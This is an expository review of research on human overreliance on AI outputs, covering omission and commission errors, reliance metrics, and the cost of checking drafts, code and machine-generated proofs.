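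How much a doctor can infer from an answer that doesn't mention an allergy depends on what she asked for. The allergy clearly belonged in the answer if she asked for everything relevant to choosing an antibiotic, but arguably not if she asked why the patient came to hospital. Many requests, such as "summarise this record", fall between these, and competent doctors could disagree about what the summary had to include. So omission errors do occur with text, but whether a given case counts as one can be disputed when the user didn't specify what she needed.

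Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis, led by Dartmouth researchers, of more than 146,000 portal conversations in primary care. It reports that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing by physicians. These omissions were in the drafts, and where physicians added the missing context, they made no omission error themselves.

### A missing permission check

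A company wants to let its customers download their invoices. An AI coding assistant writes a patch, a small change to the program, that fetches an invoice by its number. The tests pass because a customer who asks for an invoice receives the right one. But the patch never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking, so anyone who types a different number can read someone else's. A programmer reviews the patch and approves it.

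Omissions in code differ from omissions in prose because a missing line of code has a definite effect. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor still has to draw her own conclusion, but a program without a permission check lets everyone in. A reviewer who approves that program has accepted code that does the wrong thing, which is a commission error with respect to the assistant that wrote it. If she also assumes the patch is safe because an automatic security scanner reported nothing, she has made a classic omission error with respect to the scanner. A single approval can thus be an error of both types when two automated tools are involved, so researchers need to say which tool they are scoring it against.

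Missing checks may be especially easy to overlook. *Ironies of Generative AI* describes programmers who coped with large numbers of code suggestions by skimming them for certain keywords or structures. Skimming can confirm that the expected parts are there, but it is less likely to reveal a missing part unless the reviewer already has it in mind.

The closest recent experiment on human reviewers does not measure this. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant examined four real security flaws and two patches for each flaw, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the patches ran and passed the relevant tests. Participants rated each patch on questions such as whether it removed the flaw and preserved the program's existing functions, then chose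 the better one. The researchers first mentioned AI after this choice, when they falsely said that a human had written one of the two patches and let participants choose again.

Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that clearly showed how they fixed the flaw, preserved the program's functions and looked easy to install. Most ignored the information about authorship, but some switched to the patch they now believed a human had written, and a few admitted to this bias. If anything, this is a bias against AI, which is closer to disuse than to overreliance.

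The study could not count omission or commission errors. Participants had to choose one of the two patches and could not reject both. The study recorded which patch they preferred, but not whether they noticed a planted defect such as a missing check. Participants also did not know when they first chose that AI had written anything, so a poor first choice could not have come from deference to AI.

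Studies of real software projects have a different limitation, because they don't show why a reviewer accepted a change. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) covers security-related changes that coding agents proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It measures human scrutiny by how long the review took and whether the reviewers accepted the change. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which examined code from 1,000 leading GitHub projects, found that defects introduced by AI last longer when human review is shallow, which suggests that careful review matters. But review times and decisions don't show whether someone who accepted the invoice patch trusted the code she read, trusted a scanner that gave no warning, or never thought about permissions.

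### Whether a checklist restores the categories

The two categories could be defended on the grounds that the task often supplies the list that the text lacks. For example, a summary for prescribing must cover allergies and current medicines, and a patch that exposes customer data must check permissions. Each required item works like one of Skitka's gauges, so researchers can count how many the model left out and how many of those gaps the person noticed. A person who overlooks a missing allergy entry makes an omission error, while one who acts on a false entry makes a commission error.

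This reply works wherever such a list exists and people accept it. One US state has changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both items on this list concern what the filing contains, so a lawyer could satisfy them and still miss a precedent that the chatbot left out. Even an official list may therefore cover only commission errors.

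Experiments with AI reviewers illustrate how much detecting an error can depend on a standard outside the text. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of five short programs. In one set, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a faulty leap-year rule. In another, the code was wrong only by the conventions of its field. For example, one program divided an annual insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. In a further experiment with four AI models as reviewers, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how hard the convention was to infer from the code. The result does not show how often human reviewers would miss such bugs. It is consistent with the invoice case, where a reviewer cannot tell from the code alone whether a check is missing, because the same patch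 would be fine if the documents were public records.

Checklists also have to anticipate what will matter. An item such as "State any drug allergies" is nearly as definite as a gauge reading. "Identify any emergency" would cover the child with ketoacidosis, but a physician would need the same judgement to apply it that failed in the simulation. Longer and more specific lists leave less to judgement but take more time to check.

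The type of error also depends on what completes the list. If the language model that wrote the summary adds "allergies reviewed: none", it replaces the gap with a false statement, and a doctor who believes it makes a commission error. If a separate system warns her about gaps, she can start to assume that no warning means no gap. She may then miss a gap that the system fails to flag, which is the original kind of omission error.

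*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, tested a similar warning system. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six patients, with deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each patient, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The signals appear to have helped, but because the group saw both, the effect of the benchmark figures cannot be separated from that of the lights. A physician who sees a green light beside a flawed recommendation and looks no further is in much the same position as Skitka's students with a blank panel.

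When a request comes with no checklist, researchers can avoid forcing a case like the allergy into one category by recording separately that the summary lacked the allergy, that the doctor did not open the record, and that she prescribed the drug. To find out whether the gap in the summary caused the mistake, they would also need a group of doctors who had the full record and no summary. If those doctors usually found the allergy, the summary probably caused the mistake. If they missed it on page 212 of the record as often as doctors with the summary did, it would be hard to blame the mistake on reliance on AI.

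## What counts as a correct decision when an output is partly right

Researchers can avoid an argument over labels by recording what the doctor read and prescribed, but they still need a standard for the right decision before they can say she relied on the summary too much. Most measures of reliance on AI come from experiments in which the AI gives one answer that is either right or wrong. A long text can be mostly right but wrong in a few places, so whether its user looks careful or careless can depend on the measure.

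### Measures for a single answer

| Measure | Formula | Requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions | The advice and the final answer |
| Switch fraction | decisions changed to the AI's answer ÷ all decisions | Also a first answer, given before the advice |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | Also answers on a numerical scale |
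| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases of right advice after a wrong first answer | A first answer and the truth |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice after a right first answer | A first answer and the truth |

Agreement fraction is the easiest measure to collect, but unlike switch fraction, it does not separate people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

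Weight of advice measures partial reliance. If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 jellybeans, the AI suggests 800 and the person settles on 700, the weight is 0.5. The measure can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, give the example of an initial estimate of 600, advice of 544 and a final answer of 4,480, which produces a weight of −69.3. They discarded such values.

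Researchers also have to decide how far people must move towards the AI's advice for it to count as reliance. In Bo and colleagues' estimation task, people relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if any noticeable move towards the advice counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost entirely. The choice affects measured overreliance even more. By the loosest rule, people who received ordinary advice followed it 85% of the time when it was unhelpful, but by the strictest rule, the same answers gave a rate of 32%.

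The last two measures in the table come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. One measures how well people rely on the AI when it is right, and the other how well they rely on themselves when it is wrong. A perfect score on each is 1. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree at the outset, because those cases don't reveal whom the person relied on. Reporting both scores is useful because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

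Neither number means much alone, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. People who saw the advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%. Together, these figures mean that they followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, a wider but still small gap.

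All the measures except agreement require an answer that the person gave before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may make people think harder about the advice. Much ordinary chatbot use also doesn't involve answering first, since people often ask for a draft so that they don't have to write one.

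If a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice, researchers may call it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on which of three schemes they use. Some cases fit none of the schemes well. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In the largest group, 66 conversations, the student followed correct guidance and still answered incorrectly. The oldest scheme would class these cases as under-reliance, but the students had followed the advice and failed to apply it.

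### A leaflet with ten claims

Suppose a receptionist at a health centre asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet about flu vaccination. The draft makes ten claims, eight of them true. It wrongly says that parking is free and that pregnant women should not have the vaccine, which health services recommend for them. She deletes the claim about parking and prints the other nine.

| Unit of scoring | Result | Verdict on the receptionist |
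| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | She used a draft that contained errors | Overreliance |
| Claim | She made the right choice on nine claims out of ten | Mostly appropriate reliance |
| Edit distance | She changed about 10% of the text | Heavy reliance, possibly justified |
| Consequence | Pregnant patients may go without a vaccine | Serious overreliance |

Whether a whole document counts as right depends on how much error the researcher allows. If one false claim makes a draft wrong, most long drafts are wrong and most people who use them overrely. If a draft counts as right when most of it is true, the receptionist relied on it appropriately, and would have done so even if she had printed both false claims. A researcher might also treat her deletion as a rejection of the draft, although she kept nearly all of it.

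Scoring by claim seems fairer, but a colleague who printed the draft unread would score 80%, only ten points below her 90%, because eight of the ten claims were true. It is more informative to report that she kept all eight true claims and one of the two false ones. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as one claim. "The clinic is open on Mondays and Thursdays from nine to five" could be one claim or several.

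Schemmer and colleagues' measure can be applied to each claim if the receptionist first says what she believes about it. If she already knew that both false claims were false, she kept her own view on one of the two, and her relative self-reliance is 50%. Suppose instead that she knew about the parking but already believed that pregnant women should avoid the vaccine. The vaccine claim no longer counts, because the AI only confirmed her mistake, and her relative self-reliance rises to 100%. She prints the same leaflet in both cases. The higher score reasonably measures how far the AI misled her, but it would be a poor guide to whether the leaflet is safe to hand out.

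*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment that scored people item by item. Participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 AI suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible. Overreliance was the number of impossible suggestions that a person submitted. Which uses are impossible is open to dispute. The researchers included picking a deadbolt lock, but anyone who has seen a lock opened with bent wire might disagree. Participants could also earn money for each plausible use, plus a bonus for a perfect list, and had been told that copying carried no penalty. Someone who had given up on the bonus therefore had little reason to leave out a doubtful suggestion.

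Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, often divided by the length of the text. It is easy to compute because it requires no judgement about truth, but for the same reason it can't show whether an edit corrected an error. The receptionist would have had roughly the same score if she had deleted a true sentence. If she had reworded every sentence but kept both false claims, her score would have suggested that she relied on the draft much less.

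Real writers keep about as much as she did. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that 92.8% of the AI-generated text that writers inserted remained in the final document, while only 13.7% of the autocomplete suggestions that programmers accepted remained intact. Writers may check less because they can't test prose by running it, as programmers can with code. But the two groups also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions, and writers who had chosen short suggestions carefully would have had good reason to keep them.

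Only the last row of the table depends on which false claim she kept. If she had deleted the claim about pregnancy and kept the one about parking, her scores by document, claim and edit distance would have been almost the same, but the remaining error would only have annoyed a few drivers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that an awkward phrase and materially wrong advice should not automatically count as equal failures, and that results should still show how severe the errors are.

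Scoring by consequence requires someone to decide how many parking fines are as bad as one missed vaccination. Actual harm also depends on luck, since a midwife may correct the mistake before it affects anyone. Scoring the harm that was likely when the leaflet was printed removes the luck, but requires estimating how many patients would believe the claim. For a leaflet with a clear factual error, consequence still seems the best basis for judging the decision to print it, and scoring by claim seems the best way to find where that decision went wrong.

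### Measures for conversations and longer texts

Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons that measures built for single labels fail with language models. The first is that use is interactive. The receptionist might ask for a shorter version, question one sentence, or paste in her own paragraph and ask the chatbot to improve it, so there is no single moment when she accepts or rejects advice. The second is that the unit of reliance varies. She might trust the draft's choice of topics but check its dates, or adopt one phrase from a paragraph she otherwise rejects. The third is that people use the same model for many purposes, some of which have no agreed standard of success.

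The proposed measurements differ by problem. For conversations, researchers could track how much the user adopts at each turn and whether early suggestions shape later decisions. For long outputs, they could compare texts by edit distance and similarity of meaning, at both sentence and paragraph level, and record which components the user accepts. Where tasks have no correct answer, they could look at results such as whether users achieved their goals. In experiments with planted errors, they could compare how often people rely on outputs with how often the outputs are correct, and record whether people check them.

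Tracking turns and comparing texts can show how much influence the model had, but not whether the influence was good. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting suggestions even when they are incorrect, but offers measures of how similar the user's text is to the suggestions, so a writer who copies ten true sentences would score as high as one who copies ten false ones. Because similarity measures can also miss influence, *Offloading Score* (2026) separately records reusing the AI's content with little change and applying its idea in a different form.

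Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tried to measure reliance on written answers directly. Thirty-four employees of a large company each wrote replies to eight questions on topics such as leave and travel. They had an AI-drafted reply and a company document with the relevant rules. The AI's draft was accurate for four questions and unsupported by the document for the other four. Three of the researchers agreed on a model answer to each question. Raters then judged the quality of each employee's reply and whether it drew on the AI's draft.

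Employees used about 92% of the accurate drafts and 13% of the faulty ones, so they were good at telling them apart. But some replies neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the draft. When the AI wrongly said that an employee could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, one participant copied this sentence and then added the correct rule, to use a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Counting presses of the copy button would also have missed 45 of the 142 replies in which raters found that participants had used the AI's text.

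Ashktorab and colleagues classified 13 participants as under-reliers, six as over-reliers, six as both and nine as appropriate reliers. A person could be both by using a faulty draft on one question and ignoring an accurate draft on another. Their average rate of acceptance could make them look well balanced. The receptionist could make both mistakes within one text by deleting a true claim and keeping a false one.

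The counts are doubtful. The study labelled 19 people under-reliers, alone or in combination with another label, meaning that they ignored accurate AI text. But if participants used 92% of the 136 accurate drafts, they ignored only about 11, too few for each of the 19 to have ignored one. The credit card example is therefore better evidence than the classification for the claim that people can rely on text too much and too little at once.

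### Human alone, AI alone or the best use of both

A decision can also look good or bad depending on what researchers compare it with. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans", which is a different standard. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier discussion of a system that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. If the system's errors are random and give no warning, the person does best by always following it. Judged case by case, though, a person who does this overrelies whenever the system is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues reply that some errors are systematic and people can learn to recognise them, so judging each case then makes sense.

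Bo and colleagues' results show how much the comparator matters. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after receiving advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Participants alone | 36.0% |
| AI alone | 50% |
| Participants with AI advice | 46.1% |
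| Whichever of the two was right, chosen with hindsight | 62.1% |

Participants scored about ten points higher with the AI than alone, but they would have done better still by copying its answer every time. They also fell 16 points short of the best possible combination of their own answers and the AI's. That standard is demanding, because participants could not know in advance which of the two was right.

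Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. By this standard, neither Bo and colleagues' participants nor the people who judged hotel reviews relied appropriately. The standard applies to overall performance, so someone who meets it may still have accepted several wrong answers.

The right comparisons for the receptionist's leaflet are harder to establish. The AI alone would have produced a leaflet with two false claims, so she improved on it. The best combination of her work and the AI's would have removed or corrected both errors. Working alone, she might have written a shorter leaflet with six true claims and no false ones. In that case, whether the chatbot helped her depends on whether two extra facts are worth one dangerous mistake, and on what else she did with the time she saved.

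### Relying too much or choosing badly

A person can fall short of the best use of both by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two sources of loss. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and then compare four scores:

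- the baseline, from always following whichever of the two is better on average;
- the benchmark, from an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case;
- the constrained benchmark, from an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did;
- the person's actual score.

The value of combining the two is the benchmark minus the baseline, and both losses are fractions of it:

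Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree about whether 100 applicants will repay. In the 50 routine cases, the AI is right 45 times. In the other 50, which are unusual, the AI is right 15 times and the officer is right 35 times. Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following the AI in the routine cases and the officer in the unusual ones gives 80, which is the benchmark.

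The officer follows the AI 70 times, in 40 routine cases and 30 unusual ones, and can expect 60 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would choose all 50 routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and could expect 72. The reliance loss is (80 − 72) ÷ 20, or 40%, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 60) ÷ 20, or 60%. A second officer follows the AI 50 times, the ideal number, but picks the cases at random. This officer has no reliance loss but can expect only 50 correct decisions, fewer than from always copying the AI.

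This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that also used LSAT questions. Explanations had helped participants when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker with hindsight, which can exaggerate how much participants could have gained, but they report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

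If the main problem is that people struggle to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, making them more reluctant to follow AI will not help much. Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the AI's advice with about 400 people. One added a reminder to verify the answer, another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability, and the third gave the reasoning but not the answer. The table shows the LSAT results for cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column divides the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice, so a ratio of 1 means people did not distinguish between them.

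| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three groups followed less of the unhelpful advice than the group with ordinary advice. But the groups with highlighting and implicit answers also followed less of the helpful advice, and only the reminder improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. When the task was to estimate how many beans were in a jar, none of the three changes significantly improved the ratio. By the loosest rule for what counts as following advice, leaving the answer implicit in that task lowered the rate of following unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also lowered the rate for helpful advice from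 91% to 67%.

Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions generally reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. The reminder was an exception on the LSAT questions. The LSAT results don't settle whether the other two interventions were also exceptions, because the ratio for implicit answers was nearly as high as for the reminder, and the apparent drops in following helpful advice could have been due to chance.

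A score for appropriate reliance can also rise because people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

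The scores in Guo and colleagues' framework can give a dangerous error in the leaflet more weight than a trivial one, but the framework is less suited to the rest of the case. It requires a known correct answer and a prediction the person made without the AI, and it treats the final decision as a choice between that prediction and the AI's. The receptionist had no draft of her own, and she could combine, correct or rewrite sentences. The framework also assumes that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no information beyond the case and the AI's recommendation. That is reasonable when the AI highlights words in a review that the person can already read, but a language model's explanation may include a relevant fact that the user did not know.

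None of these measures establishes automation bias either, because that depends on whether the person sought and weighed the evidence. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. They found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, few measured scepticism directly, and researchers often inferred the earlier steps from the final decision. Suppose one receptionist printed the claim about pregnancy without reading it, and another printed it after calling a nurse who gave her outdated advice. Their leaflets and scores would be identical, but only the first receptionist used the draft as a substitute for checking.

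## The cost of checking and when accepting without checking is reasonable

The receptionist who printed the claim about pregnancy without reading it could have caught the mistake by phoning a nurse, and the call would have been worth the few minutes it took. But people who checked every word from a chatbot would lose much of the benefit of using one. To judge who relies on chatbots too much, we need a rule for when checking is worthwhile.

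### Weighing a check against its cost

On the cost-benefit account, a person should check an output when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the output contains a consequential error, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss the person avoids by finding it. C is the verification cost, which is the time, effort and skill needed to find out whether the output is good enough to use. L and C must be in the same unit, such as minutes or money.

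Suppose an analyst who could write a market report unaided in three hours asks a chatbot for it instead. The report makes 40 factual claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. On average two claims will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. Checking takes six minutes a claim, or four hours in all. If each claim links to the passage that supports it, checking takes one minute a claim, or 40 minutes.

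The table assumes that her checks catch 90% of errors and that she gets 1% of claims wrong when she writes them herself.

| What the analyst does | Time | Errors left, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the draft unchecked | None | 2 |
| Checks every claim without links | 4 hours | 0.2 |
| Checks every claim with links | 40 minutes | 0.2 |
| Writes the report herself | 3 hours | 0.4 |

Without links, she should accept the draft if each remaining error would lose her less than about 1 hour 50 minutes. If it would lose her between that and five hours, she should write the report herself. Above five hours, she should check the whole draft, because leaving fewer errors is then worth the extra hour of work. With links, she should check whenever an error would lose her more than about 22 minutes, and writing the report herself is never the best choice.

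Using the formula alone would have misled her, because it compares checking only with not checking. Under the formula, she should check the draft without links once an error would lose her more than about 2 hours 15 minutes, but she would then do better to write the report herself.

If the report's conclusions depend on ten of the 40 claims, she could also spend an hour checking those and accept the rest. Links may lower d as well as C, since someone who takes a minute to confirm that a source contains a figure may not notice that the source is six years old. With an agent, she would also have to decide when to check, because some actions can't be undone.

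### Experiments with mazes

The idea that people weigh mental effort against its rewards comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) applied it to AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations hadn't saved people much work. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories from scratch.

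They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted.

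| Change | Effect on overreliance |
| --- | --- |
| Highlighting the path in a small or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighting the path in a large maze | Lower |
| Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Higher, and about the same as with no path at all |
| Colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall | Zero, in a group of 15 people |
| Raising the reward for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 | Lower |

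The final study measured how much people valued the paths. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also saw the path. They gave up about 17 more credits to see the path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for one described in words.

These studies are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier or pays more. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that showed it was wrong. The blue path also required a system that could detect where its own path was illegal, and a chatbot that could detect its false claims that reliably could leave them out. Vasconcelos and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results apply to generative tasks, which often have no single correct answer.

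In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. They compared results from 29 decision tasks in earlier research. In all five tasks where the explanation made the answer easier to verify, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number of tasks, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already known.

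Their examples show that the same kind of explanation can settle one question but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can stop checking. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. In a maze, if the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one. Similarly, if a chatbot recommends a phone contract as the cheapest of three but links only to that contract's price, the user still needs the other two prices to check the claim.

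The evidence on language models fits this claim reasonably well. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

### From producing to evaluating

The aid in Skitka's flight task saved students a glance at a gauge, and a glance was also enough to check the aid. Generative AI can save someone three hours of writing but leave them with four hours of checking. Checking can take longer than writing because a writer has the source open when she copies a figure, while someone checking a draft first has to work out where the figure came from. A chatbot can also produce drafts much faster than anyone can check them, so when people move from writing to evaluating, the amount of good work they can do is limited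 by how fast they can check.

In an extreme case from October 2026, OpenAI posted papers on 372 mathematical problems in a single day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. A mathematician can easily spend days reading one difficult proof.

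Some of the papers were much easier to check. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, about 45% included code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Checking each step is mechanical, even if the proof was very hard to find.

For the other papers, somebody has to read the argument. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. The case also shows that L can be larger than it looks, since one undetected error can invalidate later work that relies on it.

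A proof checker does not establish that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement as written is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. If a slip had made the theorem easier to prove instead of false, a valid proof of the wrong theorem would pass.

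The code may also cover only part of a paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the release's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper's main result is an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Readers therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading two lines. For a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena post could not compile it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor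 cores.

Even so, checking a few definitions is usually far less work than checking a whole proof, and AI is making the formal check easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. For the analyst with the market report, a computer can confirm that her links work and perhaps that the figures match, but no program can prove that a forecast of demand is sound.

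### Whether reasonable acceptance is a bias

Experts accepted work without checking it long before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no mathematician can personally verify every result. If accepting without checking can be the best choice, some of the resulting errors come from a reasonable decision to save time, and it seems wrong to attribute them to bias.

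Fok and Weld make a similar argument about appropriate reliance. A loan officer might accept an AI's advice to approve two applications with identical details, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and overrelied on it in the second, although she could not have told the two apart. Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which accepting the AI's answer is appropriate when a person should expect the AI to do better than they would.

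That expectation can take account of where a system tends to fail. An experienced photographer can sensibly leave automatic exposure on for most pictures without checking each one, because she knows it often errs in snow and overrides it there.

The argument shows that accepting an error does not by itself prove automation bias. Its implications for the concept are less clear, because using an output as a shortcut instead of seeking evidence may be sensible or foolish. Jovchevski and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding evidence that would take unreasonable time or effort to reach. On their view, the analyst who accepts a draft without links rather than spend four hours checking it may not be biased. She probably would be if the draft had links and she ignored them. She skips the evidence in both cases, and the only difference is the time and effort needed to reach it.

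Evidence that accepting without checking is sometimes reasonable doesn't show that it usually is. People might check less as checking becomes harder, as they did in the maze tasks, and still check too little at every level of difficulty. To show that accepting without checking is usually reasonable, an experiment would have to show that the checks people skipped were not worth making.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of effort in office work. It is the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias. In it, 2,784 online workers used tables from company reports to judge whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves and scored each person on seven of them, four wrong and three right. To reject a figure, half of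 the workers only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

People who had to do the extra work of entering the value rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, as the effort-saving account predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics.

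The experiment also measured a somewhat different cost from C. Everyone had the table on screen, so the evidence was equally easy to find. The extra work began only once someone had decided the figure was wrong. A worker could have recognised an error and clicked "correct" to avoid typing, which would be shirking rather than automation bias. The study could not distinguish this from failing to notice the error.

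Its results for different kinds of error are more directly relevant to d. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand those rules may gain little from studying the table for longer, and asking an expert may be more sensible than checking alone.

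### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer questions or decline to. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the researchers chose a language model that got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

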